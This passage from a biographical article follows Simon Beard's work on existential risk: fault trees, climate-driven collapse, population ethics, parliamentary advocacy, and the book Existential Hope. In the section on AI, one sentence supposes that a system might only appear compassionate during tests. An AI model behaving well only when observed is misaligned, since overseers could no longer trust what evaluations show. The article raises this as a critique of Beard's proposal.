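| Drought ruins the main harvests | Assumed | 10% |
| Crop disease ruins the main harvests | Assumed | 5% |
| Food supply fails for either reason | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) | 14.5% |
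| Trade collapses if the food supply fails | Assumed | 20% |
| Food supply fails and trade collapses | 0.145 × 0.20 | 2.9% |

The chance of a food failure is 14.5% rather than 15% because adding the two causes would count the cases where both happen twice.

The tree also shows where intervention would help most. Halving the chance of drought lowers the final figure from 2.9% to 1.95%. Halving the chance that trade collapses after a food failure lowers it to 1.45%, because this protects people whatever caused the food failure. The comparison may be useful even if nobody trusts the exact figures.

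But the causes may not be independent. Suppose a disaster would happen only if drought, which has a 10% chance, and crop disease, which has a 5% chance, struck together. If the two are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.5%. If the disease only ever spreads during a drought, the chance is 5%, ten times higher. Bayesian networks deal with this by giving the probability of each event under every combination of the events that influence it, which requires the analyst to know much more. Rowe and Beard added that an analyst may miss important causes, and must decide when to stop looking for causes of causes.

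Other researchers had already used fault trees for nuclear war and AI. In one nuclear study, Anthony Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler put the yearly chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard thought an upper limit of 7% was itself a reason to worry, though policymakers might dismiss so wide a range as ignorance. Beard found that nobody had built a fault tree for catastrophic climate change.

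### Climate change

Beard first wrote about climate change as an existential threat in a 2017 article, which gathered predictions by economists and climate scientists and argued that the threat was credible. Beard discussed the article's faults in *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that CSER's page dates to 2 August 2019. They still thought the risk was real but no longer trusted the way people estimated it.

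Many of the predictions tied catastrophe to a particular temperature. One paper put the danger level at four degrees of warming, another at five and a third at six, and Beard found little research behind these figures. In a widely read paper, Jem Bendell imagined the sea flooding coastal nuclear reactors and the meltdowns killing everyone. Beard thought this was not credible, partly because the sea rises slowly enough for people to respond. More careful studies counted deaths from heat or failed crops and extrapolated from those. Beard valued these studies but said they could not settle whether climate change threatens civilisation, because they left out most of the ways societies might react.

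Beard and their colleague Haydn Belfield proposed working backwards, as in a fault tree, by first asking what could destabilise global civilisation and then whether a plausible change in climate could cause it. They started from the systems that keep people alive, including the biosphere, food supplies and political institutions. On this approach, a global catastrophe happens when the failure of one system spreads to others around the world. It becomes existential if people cannot restore the systems, or can do so only with great difficulty.

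The approach draws partly on work at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, whose researchers had asked which of the Earth's natural systems were leaving the range of conditions in which civilisation developed. They also looked for tipping points, at which a change becomes self-sustaining, and argued that many may lie at around 1.5 to 2 degrees of warming. Beard wanted to study societies in the same way, and said that very little such work existed.

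The fullest statement came in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021), which Beard wrote as first author with Lauren Holt, Shahar Avin, Asaf Tzachor, Luke Kemp, Phil Torres and Belfield. They wrote that many people call climate change an imminent threat to humanity but that nobody can verify the claim, and they offered a framework for investigating it, with particular attention to indirect effects.

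On the podcast Hear This Idea, Beard explained the most worrying route to collapse. Drought, soil erosion and the loss of species reduce harvests. Competition for scarcer food then strains governments, which manage resources badly or go to war. Bad management and war make the next harvest worse. Beard and Belfield called such a loop a "global systems death spiral", a phrase the magazine Vice used in a headline about Beard. No step in the loop has to be spectacular. A rise in sea level, by contrast, might do enormous damage without setting off a collapse, since people could defend some cities and leave others.

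The early steps have better support than the later ones. There is little doubt that drought and poor soil reduce harvests. The interview's write-up supports the step from harvests to conflict by citing research suggesting that a drought linked to climate change helped cause the Syrian civil war. Even if that is right, Syria is one country, its government was already under strain for other reasons, and food supplies and trade continued in the rest of the world. The step from regional wars to a worldwide collapse has no modern precedent.

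Beard said in the 2019 podcast that the cascade involved a lot of speculation. They later acknowledged that COVID-19 had been a limited test of the idea and that it had not disrupted the global food system. Food supply apparently depended on "robust systems". This is evidence against the view that any large shock will set off a chain of failures. But the pandemic mostly affected workers and transport rather than harvests, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if several major crops failed in the same year.

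A long chain of events is also less likely than it sounds. If a collapse needs five steps and each has an even chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 3%. There may be many such chains, which would raise the total probability of collapse, but estimating that total requires numbers for all of them, and the 2021 paper contains no such estimate.

The dispute continued after Kemp took up the subject with other co-authors, without Beard. Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, called the possibility of climate-driven collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored" and proposed a research agenda that included cascades through conflict and financial crises. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study the worst cases but objected that climate research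 and public debate already overemphasized extreme scenarios. This objection is less damaging to the 2021 framework than to *Climate Endgame*, because the framework concerns what a given amount of warming might do to societies. But if extreme warming is less likely than many studies assume, fewer of the possible chains will start.

Beard later helped research a smaller version of the problem. Their CSER profile lists a paper led by Aled Jones, with more than fifty authors, that used structured questioning of experts to explore how food system failures might lead to civil unrest in the United Kingdom. The paper applied the method that the review had favoured to one of the doubtful links in the climate argument.

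### Other joint work

Beard kept publishing on population ethics alongside this research. A 2020 paper argued that giving special value to the best things in life is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Beard also edited a special section on population for *The Journal of Development Studies*, with the economist Partha Dasgupta and Natalie Jones. In their introduction, the three editors complained that academics neglect the subject and leave it to ideological arguments about birth and death. Other researchers wrote the four papers that follow. Martin Kolk argued that policymakers should pay more attention to countries with low birth rates, and Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears examined how much population policy could do to limit climate change.

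Beard played a smaller part in projects with larger teams. They were sixth of 19 authors on a paper led by Gorm Shackelford, which described a bibliography of existential risk research that uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to keep up with new publications. They were 17th of 26 on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report led by Miles Brundage on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI and how to prevent it. During the pandemic, Beard joined a group led by the Cambridge conservation biologist William Sutherland that listed options for reducing the spread of the virus as lockdowns ended.

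## Programme management, public work, "Existential Hope" and the present position, 2017 to 2026

In May 2017 Beard was a postdoctoral researcher at CSER. They stood in the general election the following month but did not win a seat. Shortly before the election, they told Talking Humanities, a blog of London's School of Advanced Study, that they could not do the subject justice "simply by writing academic papers". Beard thought people often act wrongly because they forget the interests of future people and even their own future interests.

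Beard reached a larger audience through radio. The BBC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council had recently chosen them as a New Generation Thinker, under a scheme that helps early-career researchers make programmes about their work. CSER names two programmes that Beard made, "What do you do if you are a manically depressed robot?", which takes its title from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and "I love my children but are they the biggest moral mistake I ever ...", which introduced a general audience to the question of whether creating a person can be wrong. Beard also appeared on *Newsnight*, *Analysis* and *The Naked Scientists*.

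### The parliamentary group

In their Foresight Institute profile, Beard lists "establishing" the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations among their achievements. APPGs bring together MPs and peers who share an interest. Parliament recognises the groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities and universities often do the administrative work.

CSER mainly credits Cambridge students, who created the group in October 2017 after studying how other countries represent future generations in their political systems. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan had recommended such a group in a paper on British policymaking. CSER supported the students and promised a secretariat. A team photograph published by CSER shows Beard with Jones, O'Brien, the legal scholar Julius Weitzdörfer and the astronomer Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders. Beard was therefore one of several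 people who helped to set the group up, rather than its founder.

The group launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with Daniel Zeichner MP in the chair and seventeen other MPs and peers as members. Hanton (2018), in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, reported that Rees regretted the short-termism of British policy and spoke of biological, cyber and AI risks. In an article about the launch, excerpted by CSER, the students asked who speaks for the children of the 22nd century. CSER hoped that talking about future generations would lead politicians to consider existential risk. That was not certain, since an MP can care about the next generation's housing or pensions without thinking about extinction.

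Two years later the group backed a draft Future Generations Bill at a packed reception in the House of Lords, as Geraghty reported in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"* (2020). *The Big Issue* magazine was campaigning for the bill with CSER's support. CSER said the bill drew on its research, including the paper by the students Jones, O'Brien and Ryan. Beard's own influence is harder to trace. The Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank, later provided the group's secretariat, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*, and CSER listed Beard as an adviser.

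### Managing CSER's research programme

CSER promoted Beard to Senior Research Associate and Academic Programme Manager, but the date is uncertain. The podcast Hear This Idea introduced them as a research associate in September 2020, and Open Book Publishers was using both newer titles by 2023, which suggests a promotion in about 2021 or 2022. It may have come earlier, since podcast hosts do not always give a guest's exact job title. Both titles also appear in *Simon Beard*, an undated author's note in Argumenta, which published the 2019 paper on extinction.

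*Dr SJ Beard*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes the management post. Beard worked across CSER's projects and led the development of new methods for studying existential risk. They also helped to coordinate communications, fundraising and policy engagement, and to organise conferences, public lectures and visits by other researchers. Beard did not direct the centre, as the directorship is a separate post, which Sonja Amadae held in 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*.

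Beard was also a Borysiewicz Fellow at Cambridge in 2021–22. They joined the editorial board of the journal *Futures* and became an affiliated researcher at the Stockholm institute where they had spoken as a doctoral student.

In an undated interview from their time as manager, Beard told CSER about a research programme they were developing on human futures and environmental risk. Existential risk researchers often focus on technology, as either the danger or the remedy. Beard thought humanity also faced serious risks "merely from being 8 billion people trying to live well on planet Earth". Complex supply chains, dense populations and reliance on a few kinds of food leave people exposed to many shocks, from pandemics to volcanic eruptions. Space colonies or changes to human biology might remove these weaknesses, but they might prove impossible, undesirable or too slow.

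This affected Beard's idea of a solution. Engineers might deflect a particular asteroid, but a generally fragile society has to change how it organises itself, and nobody can do that alone. When people asked what they should worry about most, Beard used to suggest being curious instead, because worry does little to motivate anyone.

### *Double Debt Disaster* and the two introductions

Beard wrote *Double Debt Disaster* with Weitzdörfer, and both CSER and CSaP call it their first book. It is about injustice as a barrier to recovery from very large disasters. The title recalls a problem that became well known in Japan after the 2011 tsunami, when many households still owed money on destroyed homes and had to borrow again to rebuild. A family that owes £150,000 on its mortgage and borrows another £200,000 to rebuild ends up owing £350,000 on one house. Two families who lose identical homes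 in the same flood can therefore face very different futures, depending on what they owed beforehand.

It is unclear whether the book has come out. Neither CSER nor CSaP gives a publisher or a year, although both write about it as if Beard and Weitzdörfer had finished it.

Beard edited *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) with Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) with Tom Hobson. Open Book Publishers makes both free to read online. *The Era of Global Risk* covers models of societal collapse, the governance of science, global justice, advanced AI and the use of military AI alongside nuclear weapons. Beard wrote its first chapter, a history of the field, with Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the organisation that sets the Doomsday Clock, at the time. Beard also contributed six pages as sole author.

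### From risk to hope

Polity published Beard's *Existential Hope* on 19 September 2025. The four-part book is for general readers and covers both the threats to human survival and the anxiety and powerlessness that people feel about them.

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| The Ends of the World | Scanning the Trees; Who Would Destroy the World? |
| How Did We Get Here? | Thinking Machines; Unmasking the Powers; Utopia is a Dangerous Place; A Point of Inflection |
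| Working Together | Steering the Centuries; Not With A Bang; How (Not) to Save the World |
| Preserving Humanity | You Are Here; Standing at the Shoreline; Young, Curious, and Brave |

Beard uses "existential hope" to mean the possibility that humanity can understand the threats to its survival and shape its future to avoid them. In a talk at CSER, they said that humans may be the first species on Earth able to do this. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had already used the phrase in 2015 for the chance of something extremely good happening to humanity. Beard's version is more modest, because it requires only that people be able to avoid disaster.

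Beard accepts that existential risk is real, but claims that framing the future in terms of hope changes what people notice and do. Someone who thinks about risk may become anxious and look away, whereas someone who thinks about hope may ask what needs to change and how to help. Both framings can describe the same odds, since if the chance of catastrophe this century is one in six, the chance of avoiding it is five in six. Researchers could test Beard's psychological claim, and it may not hold for everyone. Some people act because they are frightened, and others may relax when they hear that there is hope.

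### Against utopias

Beard discussed the book in *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, a Foresight Institute podcast, and explained why aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous. They preferred to improve the world one generation at a time, which they thought was less likely to backfire.

Karl Popper made a similar argument in the 1940s. Someone who believes they know what a perfect society looks like can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it, because the benefits would last for ever. Critics then look like obstacles, and the people in charge have a reason to hide evidence that the plan is failing. With smaller reforms, people can see what went wrong and change course.

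But gradual improvement has a weakness when the danger is extinction, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. So the method needs at least one fixed aim, the aim of avoiding steps that later generations cannot reverse, and people must pursue it in advance rather than by trial and error.

It also requires some idea of what counts as better. Changes that each look like an improvement can add up to a worse world, as the Mere Addition Paradox suggests. Beard and the podcast's hosts discussed what it means for things to get better, and whether "protopia", the usual name for steady improvement without a final goal, is enough. They compared it with "viatopia", the philosopher William MacAskill's term for an intermediate state from which society could still reach one of the best futures. Viatopia is a destination to work towards, though a less rigid one than a utopia.

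Beard also suggested on the podcast that people can use their own sense of the right thing to do as a practical guide, without an abstract philosophical theory. This is surprising from someone who spent years looking for a coherent population axiology. The two positions can be consistent, since we can know how to treat our neighbours without knowing how to rank populations of different sizes. But population ethics, Beard's early subject, exists because firmly held moral intuitions contradict one another when a choice affects who will live. Decisions about climate change or nuclear weapons are choices of this kind, so moral common sense is probably least reliable for the decisions that matter most.

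### Against heroes

In the book, Beard rejects the idea of heroic rescue because the danger, in Beard's view, comes mostly from how societies work. One person is unlikely to solve a problem that no individual created, and anyone who thinks it is their job to save the world will probably feel powerless. Beard argues that people can escape this by finding hopes they share and acting on them together. The podcast, which Acast distributes as *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, covered how to have agency without guilt, how to make existential hope only "reasonably demanding", and why no disaster is entirely natural. An earthquake may be nobody's fault, but people decide where to build and how strongly. Beard had made the same point about vulnerability at CSER.

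Stanislav Petrov, whom Beard also talked about, is an awkward case for this view because he can easily be seen as one man who saved the world. In September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He had no grand plan, but used his judgement and declined to escalate. His example supports Beard's trust in ordinary conscience better than it supports the claim that safety is a collective project. One could combine the two by saying that a well-organised society would not let so much depend on who was on duty that night.

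A practical difficulty with the collective view is that when everyone shares responsibility for a problem, each person can leave it to somebody else. Beard wanted to use participatory tools for making global decisions, which would give people something definite to do. Their discussion on the podcast also covered the trade-offs of this bottom-up approach. An emergency like Petrov's, which lasted minutes, would leave no time to consult anyone.

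### AI in the book and the interviews

"Thinking Machines" opens the part of the book about how humanity got into its present position, so Beard treats the subject as part of a longer history. Five months before publication, in Metacast's *Why the Future Matters* (2025), Beard and the host discussed what the episode description calls "the myth of the unstoppable tech future". They also discussed three theories of what makes a life go well: pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain things that are good in themselves. A government or company that builds technology to increase welfare has to choose between these theories, at least implicitly.

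On the later podcast, Beard said that decisions about AI need input from people with many kinds of experience, as well as from experts. They also thought it might be safer to build AI with compassion and curiosity about human values than to give it a rigid list of rules. A list covers only the situations its writers foresaw, whereas a system that cared about people and tried to find out what they valued could, in principle, handle new ones sensibly.

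Rules have the advantage that outsiders can check whether a system has followed them. It is much harder to tell whether a system is compassionate or only behaves that way during tests. Curiosity about human values is not enough by itself, because a con artist may be very curious about what people want. Beard's proposal therefore depends heavily on compassion, the harder of the two to verify.

### Reception

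Stephen Cherry, the Dean of Chapel at King's College, Cambridge, reviewed the book for the *Church Times* on 19 December 2025. Cherry (2025) called it "remarkably lucid" and praised its summaries of thinkers and concepts. He distinguished Beard's hope from cheerfulness or denial, and described it as the result of courage, curiosity and compassion. Beard had worked on compassion before, in a CSER report on mental health during the pandemic, written with the psychologist Paul Gilbert and two others.

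Cherry, who wrote as a Christian, had mild reservations. He noted that Beard finds religious stories of apocalypse unhelpful and is unsympathetic to heroic action and striving for utopia. But he welcomed the ending, in which Archbishop Desmond Tutu explains *ubuntu*, an African idea that emphasises belonging, community and relationships.

Cherry was most impressed by Beard's conclusion that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already harming and dehumanising the most vulnerable people. He took the main question to be whether humanity, in the sense of humane life, will survive, rather than whether the species will. This is a considerable change of emphasis from Parfit, who thought extinction far worse than a war that left a few survivors. But Beard and Kaczmarek had moved some way towards it in 2022, when they argued that people could survive for millions of years and still lose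 most of what makes survival valuable.

In one of the endorsements on the publisher's page, Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, calls Beard "one of the founders of the field". This is generous, since Beard was still finishing their doctorate when CSER was about three years old, and FHI was older than CSER.

### The present position

Beard's post at CSER seems to have ended in 2025. Metacast introduced them as a Senior Research Associate there on 29 April. Polity's author note for the September book gives both Cambridge titles, although publishers often prepare such notes months ahead. In December, Cherry wrote that Beard "worked at this centre for a decade". The Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff list, which covers CSER, did not include Beard in 2026.

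CSaP's website still calls Beard Academic Programme Manager, and the Foresight Institute used the old description on its podcast, introducing them as a researcher at CSER. Neither CSER nor Beard has publicly given a date or reason for the departure.

According to a profile they wrote after the book came out, Beard is a research affiliate of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The University of Cambridge formed the institute from three existing research centres, including CSER, so Beard still has a formal connection with their former colleagues. Beard also teaches AI strategy for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and mentors students and researchers who work on existential risk.

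Their other current role is a senior fellowship at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which the company describes as a corporate think tank for independent research. Microsoft's *Meet the first cohort of AI Economy Institute senior fellows* (2026), dated 13 January, lists Beard under the University of Cambridge. The biography Microsoft published predates the announcement, since it says Beard "is writing" the book on existential hope.

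The first cohort has 24 scholars in 14 teams, all studying AI and higher education. Beard's partner is Matthew Connelly, a historian and vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia University. According to Microsoft, their project starts from the fact that students and researchers are changing universities by adopting AI for themselves. Connelly and Beard planned to study how people in universities see, use and regulate AI, then propose strategies to encourage the best practices. They also want courses on AI to combine computer science with the humanities and social sciences.

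Microsoft sells AI products to universities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, however much freedom it gives its fellows. In the same month, the company's chief data scientist published *Degrees of Change* (Lavista Ferres, 2026), a book of the institute's research with contributions from 14 groups of scholars. The cohort also had 14 teams, so the book probably includes Connelly and Beard's work.
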